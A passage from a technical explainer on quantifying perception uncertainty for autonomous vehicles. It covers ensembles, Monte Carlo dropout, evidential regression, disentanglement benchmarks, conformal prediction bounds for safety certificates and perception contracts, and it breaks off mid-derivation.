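Few engineers would train 128 networks, but a single network can produce 128 different predictions using dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave dropout on at run time. The vehicle then passes the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs as the predictions of an ensemble. The formulas for the two variances stay the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes dropout as an efficient approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over all networks compatible with the data.

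The size of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions $c_i$, and dropout removes each one with probability $p$ and scales up the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance across passes is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

With the same weights, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 makes this almost four times as large, although the training data have not changed.

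### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, obtain both estimates from one pass through one network. They assume that the distance is Gaussian with an unknown mean and variance, and they place a distribution over those two unknowns:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\, \sigma^2/\nu)$$

Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance. The network outputs the four numbers $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each image. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

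$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, just as the variance of an average of $n$ measurements is the variance of one measurement divided by $n$. Amini and colleagues therefore interpret $\nu$ as a number of virtual observations. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the aleatoric variance is 0.25 m². The epistemic variance is 0.05 m² for $\nu = 5$, close to the ensemble's value on the motorway, and about 14 m² for $\nu = 0.018$, as at the roadworks.

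Averaging the Gaussian over its unknown mean and variance gives a Student-t distribution for the distance. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of that distribution plus a penalty, $\lambda\,|d-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which pushes the network to output less evidence where its prediction is wrong. Amini and colleagues found that the network is overconfident without the penalty and that too large a $\lambda$ inflates the uncertainty.

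Unfortunately, the likelihood does not determine the split. For a given $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, it depends on the other two outputs only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 3$, the following outputs all give 0.6 and fit every possible measurement equally well:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Total (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
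| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed this ambiguity in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*. Only the penalty favours one row over another, and it does so on the wrong basis. It lowers $\nu$ in proportion to the size of the error, so the effect is strongest where the noise is largest. Since the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric one divided by $\nu$, a noisy but thoroughly familiar scene can get a high epistemic estimate.

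### Run-time cost and blind spots

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image | What the epistemic estimate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network | 1 | 1 | Everything (there is no epistemic estimate) |
| Ensemble | typically 5 to 10 | typically 5 to 10 | Errors that all members share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | from 5 to over 100 | Errors that all passes share |
| Evidential regression | 1 | 1 | Unfamiliar images that the network represents like familiar ones |

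Amini and colleagues timed the methods on small tabular datasets, running five samples in parallel for dropout and the ensemble. Dropout took 2.9 to 3.5 milliseconds, ensembles took 3.3 to 3.8, and evidential regression took about 0.8 to 1.2. All fit easily into the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. But an image network that needs 20 milliseconds per pass would take three frames to run five passes in sequence. Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ELLIPSE*, chose evidential regression over ensembles for this reason in a LiDAR system that plans paths for robots on staircases.

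Ensembles can miss errors that their members share, which matters most for a certificate. Suppose the car ahead is 15 m away, but the five networks give their motorway predictions, which average 20.1 m. The error is 5.1 m, yet the standard deviation of their outputs is only 0.23 m. This can happen because the members share their training data, labels and design. For example, if a misaligned LiDAR made every training distance 1 m too long, all the members would learn the same 1 m error, and the spread of their outputs would not reveal it.

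Wizgall and colleagues give a formula for the missing part. Let $f(z)$ be the correct prediction for an image, and let the expectation and variance run over all functions that remain plausible given the data. The expected squared error due to epistemic uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(z)) + \big(\text{prediction} - E[f(z)]\big)^2$$

Disagreement between networks can at best estimate the variance, and all the methods tested tracked the variance better than they tracked the sum of the variance and the squared bias. Disagreement leaves out the network's own bias, which comes from a design that is too simple or from imperfect training. The lane car's steering could not average away this kind of error.

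Single-network methods have the additional problem that their outputs depend only on the features the network extracts from an image. If the network has learned to ignore colour, a yellow line can produce nearly the same features as a white one, and $\nu$ will be as high at the roadworks as on the motorway. Spectral normalisation, which constrains the layers so that different inputs keep different features, helps to some extent. Wizgall and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation with the true epistemic error by about 0.1 for evidential networks but had no effect on it for ensembles or dropout.

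### Evidence on the split

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first benchmark of how well methods separate the two uncertainties. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on two photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The networks had to name the object in each photograph, so the decomposition used entropy instead of variance. For the twelve methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Two estimates that rank the images in almost the same order give little information about which kind of uncertainty is present.

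Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and networks therefore have less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing two unrelated estimators, an ordinary network's confidence and a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The distance measure was the best at recognising unfamiliar images, but they had fitted it to the same type of image corruption that they tested it on. It was no longer ahead when they made the corruption one level stronger.

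*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that correlated estimates do not prove that disentanglement has failed, and proposes changing one uncertainty while holding the other fixed. Wizgall and colleagues went further and built tasks in which they knew the true values of both uncertainties. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, drew the function to be learned from a known family and added noise of known size. They could then compute how much the functions that remained plausible given each training sample differed at every input. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four noise patterns and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds.

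Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic. The best methods used Gaussian processes, either alone or on top of a neural network. Evidential networks were among the worst.

These results showed less entanglement than those of 2024. True aleatoric uncertainty and the true variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the estimates was 0.36 for ensembles, 0.50 for dropout, 0.57 for evidential networks and 1.00 for an evidential version of boosted decision trees. By this measure ensembles do not mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since their estimates are no more correlated than the true values. But if epistemic uncertainty includes the network's bias, the true correlation for ensembles and dropout falls to 0.26, and the estimates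 from both are more correlated than that.

Neither benchmark is conclusive for a perception network that estimates a distance. Mucsányi and colleagues tested image classification rather than regression, and Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers from at most 21 inputs, far fewer than an image contains.

Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. The amount by which uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data depends on how the data are gathered, as in Young's example, and on how the network learns from them. The usual formulas include neither. They estimate this future change from the current model, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. In simple models where the correct answer could be computed, the estimates were poor after a few examples and became accurate as examples accumulated. This is a problem for safety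 because engineers need the epistemic estimate most where examples are few.

### The dispute over evidential learning

Jürgens and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments on classification, regression and count data, that the epistemic output of an evidential network does not match the spread one would get by retraining on fresh samples of data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, concluded that when evidential methods succeed in practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. Adding a separate treatment of model uncertainty helped, but it requires extra computation, and the main attraction of evidential methods is that they need little.

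Defenders of evidential learning, such as Gao and colleagues, emphasise that it takes less computation and is widely used in applications. They can also point out that many applications need only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that picking out unfamiliar inputs or choosing images for labelling only requires stranger images to get higher scores. In the 2024 benchmark, evidential methods were considerably better than the others at one such ranking task, predicting which answers were wrong.

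This defence is fair if a robot uses the score to decide when to stop and ask for help, but a reachability computation needs an error bound in metres. Multiplying every epistemic variance by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes a bound based on them ten times as wide.

Dong and colleagues encountered the problem of scale in their work on staircases. The network's predicted uncertainty matched its errors on the training data but was too small for its errors on the test data. They attribute this to the network learning its uncertainty from errors in familiar conditions. To address this, they added synthetic LiDAR scans from slightly shifted positions to the training data, then corrected the predicted uncertainty using separate recorded data. The next section discusses such corrections.

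### Tests for a particular network

Published rankings say little about a particular camera and network, so an engineer should run some tests before using the estimates.

Both estimates can be tested by training the network on a quarter of the images, then half, then all of them, and comparing the estimates on images never used for training. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data grows. In simple statistical models, the epistemic variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Deep networks need not follow that rate, but an estimate that stays level has failed the test. The aleatoric estimate should settle at a constant value, although it may be off at first because a network trained on few images can memorise them. More motorway data should not lower the epistemic estimate on roadworks images, so those are worth checking separately.

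The epistemic estimate should rise on unfamiliar scenes, which can be tested by leaving one condition out of the training data. Testing a single condition is not enough, however. Wizgall and colleagues trained networks on chemical measurements of white wine and then tested them on red. With ensembles, a random red wine had a higher epistemic estimate than a random white one 97% of the time. With evidential networks the figure was 48%, no better than chance. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that only the combination of properties differed. The figure for ensembles dropped to 67%, and the two methods that had done best in the main benchmark scored about 54%. This was a single comparison with 134 wines of each colour, but it suggests that an estimate that rises at night may not rise for a yellow line in daylight.

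The aleatoric estimate should not rise on unfamiliar scenes if they are no noisier than the training images. Kendall and Gal stated in 2017 that it does not rise, but Bickford Smith and colleagues call such general claims misleading. An engineer could test this by filming a white line on a test track, then covering it with yellow tape and filming it again in the same light. A rise in the variance output would then indicate a fault in the estimate, whereas a rise at real roadworks at night might reflect real noise.

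Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to the training distances should raise the aleatoric variance by 0.25 m², in the example from 0.25 to 0.50 m². The epistemic variance may also correctly rise, because noisier examples constrain the network less. Doubling the number of images at the same time roughly cancels that effect, so any remaining rise in the epistemic estimate is noise wrongly counted as epistemic uncertainty.

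An ensemble can pass all of these tests even if its members are all wrong in the same direction. Only comparing the predictions with accurate measurements can reveal such an error. The comparison should use the average signed error at each site, because errors of +1 m at one site and −1 m at another would cancel in an average over the whole dataset. If the average at a site is much larger in magnitude than the spread between the members, there is a bias that the epistemic estimate does not cover.

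## Calibrating the estimates into bounds

A reachability computation needs a set of permitted errors, and a predicted standard deviation does not supply one. Suppose the distance network from the previous section outputs 20.1 m with a standard deviation of 0.55 m. Two standard deviations, ±1.1 m, give a 95% bound if the errors are Gaussian with zero mean and the standard deviation is correct. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 75% coverage at two standard deviations, and guaranteeing 95% takes almost 4.5. If the predicted standard deviation is half the true one, even Gaussian errors stay within ±1.1 m only 68% of the time. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) describes the variance from its own ensemble as heuristic, because training never compares it with a correct value.

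Conformal prediction avoids these assumptions by taking the bound from recorded errors.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard version is called split because the engineer divides the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on the training part and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the $N$ calibration examples, compute a score that is large when the prediction is bad. The simplest score is the absolute error, $s_i = |\mu(z_i) - d_i|$.
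3. Sort the scores so that $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$.
4. Choose the permitted failure probability $\alpha$ and take the score at rank $k$ as the threshold $q$:

$$q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

5. For a new image $z$, report the interval $\mu(z) \pm q$.

The interval contains the true distance with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For example, if four calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the five, so it exceeds the other four with probability 1/5. The largest calibration score is therefore an 80% bound on the new score. In general, the new score is at most $s_{(k)}$ with probability at least $k/(N+1)$, which explains the $N+1$ in the formula.

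The argument requires exchangeable data. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not. Ten thousand frames from one rainy drive are only one sample of the weather, so a bound computed from them may not hold on the next drive. The argument does not require a Gaussian distribution or a good network, since a poor network gets a wide interval.

### Scores scaled by the predicted uncertainty

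With the absolute error as the score, every image gets the same bound. Dividing by the network's standard deviation changes that:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu(z_i) - d_i|}{\sigma(z_i)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \mu(z) \pm q\,\sigma(z)$$

The ensemble in the previous section had a total standard deviation of 0.55 m on the motorway and 3.77 m at the roadworks. If calibration gives $q = 2.4$, the bounds are ±1.3 m and ±9.0 m.

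This also solves part of the problem of scale. If every standard deviation the network outputs is ten times too small, the scores and $q$ become ten times larger, and the interval stays the same. Calibration can't correct a standard deviation that is right on some images and wrong on others. The five networks that agreed on 20.1 m when the car ahead was 15 m away had an error of 5.1 m, which gives a score of 9.3. If such scenes make up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the calibration data, $q$ rises to about 9.3, and every ordinary motorway image gets a bound of ±5.1 m. If they are rarer, they can fall among the permitted failures, and the bound then doesn't cover them.

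Recent methods try to make interval widths respond more to epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) proposes EPICSCORE, which takes any score and fits a Bayesian model of how it varies with the input. EPICSCORE averages the predicted distribution over all plausible models and uses the resulting cumulative probability as a new score. Where examples are few, the averaged distribution is broad, so the same threshold corresponds to a wider interval. *CREDO* (2026) argues that EPICSCORE may need large calibration samples and that its epistemic part is hard to interpret. CREDO splits the width of each interval into aleatoric noise, an epistemic allowance and the slack that calibration adds. An engineer can use the split to decide whether to improve the sensor or gather more data, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the whole interval.

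### One score per trajectory

A safety certificate covers a run, and the frames within a run depend on each other. One way to handle this dependence is to calibrate each time step separately, using each trajectory's score at that step, and to allow each of the $T$ steps a failure probability of $\alpha/T$. The union bound then gives a guarantee for the whole run, just as it extended the pointwise guarantee to the whole trajectory. Geng and colleagues note that this becomes too conservative to be useful for long runs.

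The alternative is to keep only the largest score from each trajectory,

$$S_i = \max_{k \le T}\; \frac{|v_{i,k}|}{\sigma_{i,k}}$$

and to apply split conformal prediction to these $N$ maxima. If a new trajectory's maximum is at most $q$, so is every score in it. Independent drives under the same conditions are exchangeable however strongly the errors within each drive depend on each other.

Each trajectory now counts as one example, so calibration needs more data. With 99 calibration trajectories, $\alpha = 0.05$ gives rank $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, and the bound is the 95th smallest score. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the rank is 99, so the bound is the largest score and depends on a single drive. For $\alpha = 0.005$ the rank is 99.5, which rounds up to 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the bound is infinite.

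The union bound needs far more data than the maximum. For 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, each step gets a failure probability of 0.0005, so a finite bound takes 1,999 trajectories instead of 19. The union bound is also wider, by an amount that depends on how long errors last. For Gaussian errors, it gives 3.48 standard deviations, while the maximum gives 3.47 if errors are independent between steps and 1.96 if they stay constant throughout each run.

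When the bound is based on a maximum, the worst moment or the noisiest variable can set it for everything else. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by the typical error of that variable at that time step. The paper studies errors in a learned model of the dynamics, where the same problem arises. In a five-dimensional system with one variable 20 times as noisy as the others, omitting this division made the final set 554 times larger in volume.

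The other disadvantage, which matters more for the lane car, is that conformal prediction produces a set of permitted errors. It replaces an assumption about the noise with data, but the reachability computation again treats all of the error as adversarial and so ignores the fact that the noise averages out. With the earlier bias and noise of 0.3 m each, a 99% bound on the largest error over 1,000 frames is about 0.3 + 4.3 × 0.3 = 1.6 m. The certified offset is then also 1.6 m, which is outside the lane, whereas treating bias and noise separately gave 0.73 m.

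The engineer can restore this by feeding each recorded error sequence through the steering rule, starting from zero offset, and using the largest resulting offset as the new score. Huang and colleagues similarly score the error that accumulates over a run. Scoring each step's error separately made their final sets 11 times larger. For the lane car, though, the bound holds only for one steering gain, and it assumes that the errors would have been the same had the car been elsewhere in the lane.

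### What the probability averages over

The guarantee so far is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the calibration data and the new trajectory. An engineer calibrates once and then drives many times, so the coverage she gets depends on her particular calibration set. With 99 independent calibration trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, coverage averages 95% across possible calibration sets, but one set in twenty gives a threshold with coverage below 91%.

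A training-conditional guarantee holds for the threshold actually computed, with a stated confidence:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\left[\,\Pr(S_{new} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

This is the nested form from the section on certificates, with $\alpha$ now the inner probability and $\delta$ the outer one. To achieve it, the engineer picks a higher rank. Suppose $q$ is the $(m+1)$-th largest of $N$ scores. It is too low only if at most $m$ calibration scores exceed the true $1-\alpha$ quantile. Each score does so with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of this is

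$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

and the engineer chooses the largest $m$ that keeps the sum at or below $\delta$. For $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the marginal rule takes the fifth largest score, which is too low for 43.6% of calibration sets. The second largest is too low for 3.7%. Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times in simulation and found 44.2% and 3.7%.

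The extra confidence costs little once there are enough data. In their five-dimensional example it increased the volume of the final set by 27% for 100 trajectories, or about 5% per dimension, and by 3% for 5,000. But the smallest usable dataset is larger:

| Permitted failure probability $\alpha$ | Trajectories for a finite marginal bound | Trajectories for a finite bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
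| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |

Both guarantees also average over situations. If 96% of drives are on ordinary motorway and 4% pass through roadworks, a bound that always holds on the motorway and never at the roadworks has 96% coverage. Dividing by $\sigma$ reduces this risk only if $\sigma$ rises at the roadworks. Calibrating the roadworks drives separately removes it, but this requires at least 59 such drives for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, and the car has to detect which bound applies. Geng and colleagues instead divide the drives by vehicle state, as the next section describes.

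A conformal bound covers both aleatoric and epistemic errors, because the score measures an error's size, not its cause, but it covers them only to the extent that they occur in the calibration data. For scenes missing from those data, such as those with the yellow marking, the bound relies on the assumption that future drives are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Conformal methods for a changed environment, discussed under deployment, weaken that assumption, with trade-offs.

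### A cruise controller with conformal tubes

The cruise control study by Li and colleagues combines most of these techniques. Their simulated car uses two front cameras to follow another car. Three networks with different architectures each output a mean and a variance for the distance, and the researchers use the law of total variance to merge these into $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They trained the networks on 29,580 samples from the driving simulator Carla, all with the same map, the same model of lead car and clear weather at noon. They calibrated on another 10,000 samples, using the error divided by $\sigma$ as the score.

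The controller also needs the relative speed, which it computes from the distances in two successive frames. Both distance intervals must hold, so the probability falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. Li and colleagues assume that the car knows its own speed exactly and that the lead car's speed is constant. Predicting ahead therefore adds no uncertainty, and the intervals at the next three steps, one second apart, can be calculated from the current one. These intervals form a tube, and the controller chooses accelerations that keep the entire tube at a safe distance.

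The tube widens quickly. If both frames have the same $\sigma$, the relative speed is uncertain by $2q\sigma$ per time step, and the half-width of the distance interval grows from $q\sigma$ to $7q\sigma$ in three steps. To reach that extreme, the estimated distance must be too long by $q\sigma$ in one frame and too short by $q\sigma$ in the other. A persistent error would be the same in both frames and cancel out of the speed, so the estimated distance would stay wrong by only $q\sigma$.

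There may be no safe acceleration if the tube is wide. Li and colleagues therefore let the optimiser choose the multiple of $\sigma$ too, and reward larger multiples. They use the chosen value $\hat q$ to compute a failure probability $\hat\alpha = 1 - \hat n/(n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the number of the $n$ calibration scores at or below $\hat q$. If 9,500 of 10,000 scores are at or below $\hat q$, $\hat\alpha$ is about 5%, and the stated probability of staying safe over the next three seconds is about 90%.

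Split conformal prediction does not justify that last figure. Its guarantee is an average over images for a value of $\alpha$ fixed in advance, whereas the optimiser picks $\hat q$ after seeing the current images. If the optimiser tends to pick small multiples when the lead car is close, and the networks are overconfident at close range, the stated probability is too high when a collision is most likely.

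Li and colleagues report good coverage at the 80% level on test drives under the training conditions. The intervals widened beyond 20 m, where the lead car shrinks to a black pixel. They tested unfamiliar inputs by changing the conditions to heavy rain and to night, and hostile inputs by altering the pixels in the direction that increases the networks' loss fastest. The intervals widened in both tests, and more so under stronger attacks, as they should, which gives the controller useful warning. But the calibration drives contained neither rain nor attacks, so the guarantee does not extend to them, and a wider interval can still miss the true distance. In the cruise control run they present, the car started too close, braked hard and was following at a safe distance after about two seconds. The perception step took about 14 milliseconds, fast enough for 30 frames per second.

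### When the bound changes the controller

A controller designed around a bound drives differently from the one that collected the calibration data. It visits different states, so the camera takes different images and the perception errors may be larger.

Suppose a car should stay at least 10 m behind the one ahead, and its controller aims for a gap of $10 + r$ metres, where $r$ is a margin for perception error. Suppose also that the network is less accurate at longer range, and that in 95% of runs its largest error is below a fifth of the intended gap. The engineer collects calibration drives with $r = 0$, finds a bound of 2 m and sets $r = 2$. At the new gap of 12 m, the 95% bound is 2.4 m, so the certificate is wrong. Recalibrating gives $r = 2.4$, but this raises the bound to 2.48 m. With further recalibration the margin approaches 2.5 m, where it would equal the bound, but at every step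 it is still smaller than the bound.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the effect is far worse. A system must keep $x \ge 0$. The model predicts that a positive control input raises $x$, but in reality it lowers $x$. The calibration controller always applies a small negative input, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. The model error recorded in these runs then sets the margin of a safety filter, which relies on the model and so applies a large positive input as a precaution. For suitable parameters, every run now fails. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but no conformal bound from the original drives could have revealed it.

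Weighted conformal methods are meant to correct for such changes by giving more weight to old drives that resemble those of the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes these weights as hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) covers the case where other road users react to the changed controller, and looks for a margin, like the 2.5 m in the example, at which the distribution stops shifting.

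Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee at every step on the way to such a margin. Their procedure runs in episodes. In episode $j$ the system drives with margin $r_j$, and calibration on those drives gives a threshold $q_j$. Suppose that changing the margin by one metre can change any run's score by at most $\kappa$ metres. The next margin is then large enough if

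$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

For $\kappa < 1$ the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} \;\text{ if } q_j \le r_j, \qquad r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} \;\text{ if } q_j > r_j$$

In the car-following example, $\kappa$ is 0.2. With $r_0 = 0$ and $q_0 = 2$, the rule immediately gives a margin of 2/0.8 = 2.5 m. With a cautious initial margin of 8 m, the threshold is 3.6 m and the margin falls to 4.3, 3.1 and 2.7 m, staying above the error bound for the new gap at each step. If $\kappa$ is below 1/3, the margins converge, apart from sampling error.

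In simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this 2025 method on a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed to keep the pedestrian within the predicted tube in 90% of runs. When they recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had settled. Coverage also collapsed when they kept the first threshold throughout. The corrected rule met the target while the margin shrank to about 0.78. In the 2026 paper, they applied the idea to errors in a dynamics model and steered a simulated vehicle through a maze, again with a target of 90%. Coverage was 66.8% when they calibrated once, 87.2% with plain recalibration and 99.8% with the correction. None of the three methods caused a collision, so a violated bound does not necessarily mean an unsafe run. The 99.8% coverage suggests that the correction is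 conservative. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem for several agents whose margins change together.

Neither paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deals with a camera, for which a useful $\kappa$ would be hard to find. They either estimate $\kappa$ from data or derive it by assuming that the dynamics and the controller respond smoothly to small changes. The value given by their formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. A perception network's error can jump when the car moves slightly and a reflection or another vehicle enters the image, and then no useful $\kappa$ exists.

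Choosing a score that hardly depends on the controller avoids part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues changed the starting states, the controller or both, their sets still contained at least 99.98% of trajectories, against a target of 95%. Sets calibrated directly on the recorded positions were about six times smaller, but their coverage fell as low as 11.3%. The method works because the noise in their system is the same wherever the system goes, which is usually not true of perception error.

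The circularity disappears if the controller stays fixed. An engineer can choose a generous margin, build the controller, collect new calibration drives with it and compute a training-conditional threshold. If the threshold is no larger than the margin, the bound holds for that controller with confidence $1-\delta$, and no $\kappa$ is needed. In the car-following example, a margin of 3 m would normally pass with enough drives, since the true 95% bound at a gap of 13 m is 2.6 m. If the check fails and the engineer tries a larger margin, they have to divide $\delta$ among the attempts. This procedure requires driving the new controller before its bound has any guarantee, which is easy in a simulator or on a closed track. The iterative method is for when even those drives need a guarantee in advance.

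## Carrying calibrated error bounds through the loop as sets

A wider error bound is more likely to hold for a perception network, but it also makes the reachable sets larger and safety harder to prove. So far we have used a single bound for every position of the lane car. A bound that varies with the state can be tighter without being less reliable, if there are enough data in each part of the state space.

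### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, put both requirements into one definition. Let $o(x,e)$ be the estimate that the perception system produces in state $x$ under environmental conditions $e$, such as lighting. A perception contract is a map $M$ that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each state and meets two conditions:

- Conformance: $o(x,e) \in M(x)$ for every state $x$ in a region $\tilde X$ and every condition $e$ in a set $E$.
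- Correctness: the system stays safe from every starting state even if the estimate in each state $x$ can take any value in $M(x)$.

Together these make the real system safe, provided that $\tilde X$ contains every state the system reaches. In practice, the engineer can choose $\tilde X$ without knowing the reachable states exactly in advance, by starting with a crude over-approximation and then using the contract to prove a much tighter one.

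For the lane car, the bound from the first example is $M(x) = [x-0.1,\ x+0.1]$. A contract can also be off-centre. If the network always places the car between 0.15 and 0.25 m too far to the right, then $M(x) = [x+0.15,\ x+0.25]$, and the car settles between 0.15 and 0.25 m left of the lane centre. A bound on the absolute error would have to be ±0.25 m, which includes errors to the left that never happen.

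Li and colleagues learn contracts from simulated data. They sample states and conditions, fit the centre of $M(x)$ to the estimates by regression, and then fit a radius that contains a chosen fraction of them. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ samples lies inside the contract, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the true fraction $p$, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

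A gap of 1% at $\delta$ = 0.1% takes about 34,500 samples. Next, the algorithm computes reachable sets with the contract in place of the perception system. If a set lies partly outside the safe region, the algorithm splits the starting states, discards lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and refits the contract. If a set lies entirely outside, the algorithm returns a counterexample.

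Li and colleagues' main test was a simulated aircraft landing by camera. The approach begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates and was tight enough to prove a safe landing. It discarded some conditions with nearly ideal ambient light because glare from the sun hid the runway points. Eight of ten simulated landings under discarded conditions left the safe region, while all 30 under accepted conditions stayed inside it.

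The proof assumes that every estimate lies in the contract, but Li and colleagues set a target of only 90% of individual estimates for the landings, and lowered it to 70% for a drone flying through gates, whose perception was more sensitive. The 30 safe landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which about 410 lay outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof's assumption therefore failed in at least some of these landings, and one of them did leave the computed reachable sets, although it stayed safe. The statistical argument also has a gap, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. With 40,000 samples and a simple regression, the effect is probably small.

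The proof treats the accepted lighting conditions as a set, so it needs no distribution over them once the contract is correct. It accounts for ignorance about unsimulated conditions only by assuming that the aircraft won't meet them.

A contract takes the true state as input, but a vehicle does not know the true state while driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore uses a learned map from the estimate to an error bound, which the controller can use directly. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn the set of states that could have produced an estimate and have the controller act on the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this method prevented 33 of the violations and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. They suggest that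 it failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not always contain the true state, which is again a failure of conformance.

### One error bound per region

A contract of this kind lacks a probability for the whole run. Geng and colleagues supply one by giving each region of the state space its own conformal bound.

For the lane car, regional error bounds can give a tighter interval of possible offsets than a single bound. Suppose the perception error is at most 0.1 m within 0.3 m of the lane centre and at most 0.25 m further out. With a gain of 0.4 and a start within 0.5 m of the centre, the interval shrinks over four steps to ±0.40, ±0.34, ±0.30 and ±0.28 m. From then on the car is always in the inner region, where the smaller bound applies, and the interval shrinks towards ±0.1 m. With a single bound of 0.25 m, the interval would never shrink below ±0.25 m.

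The procedure of Geng and colleagues has five steps:

1. Record $N$ trajectories driven by the controller to be certified, with true states and estimates.
2. Divide the state space into $M$ boxes $S_1, \dots, S_M$.
3. For each trajectory $j$ that visits box $S_i$, take the largest error made there as the score: $s_{i,j} = \max\{\, |v_{j,k}| : x_{j,k} \in S_i \,\}$.
4. Give each box a share $\alpha_i$ of the permitted failure probability, with $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$.
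5. Set the bound $\eta_i$ for each box to the conformal quantile of its scores at level $1-\alpha_i$.

To see why the bounds hold together, let $E_i$ be the event that a new trajectory makes an error larger than $\eta_i$ at some moment in box $S_i$. Conformal prediction gives $\Pr(E_i) \le \alpha_i$. The union bound then gives

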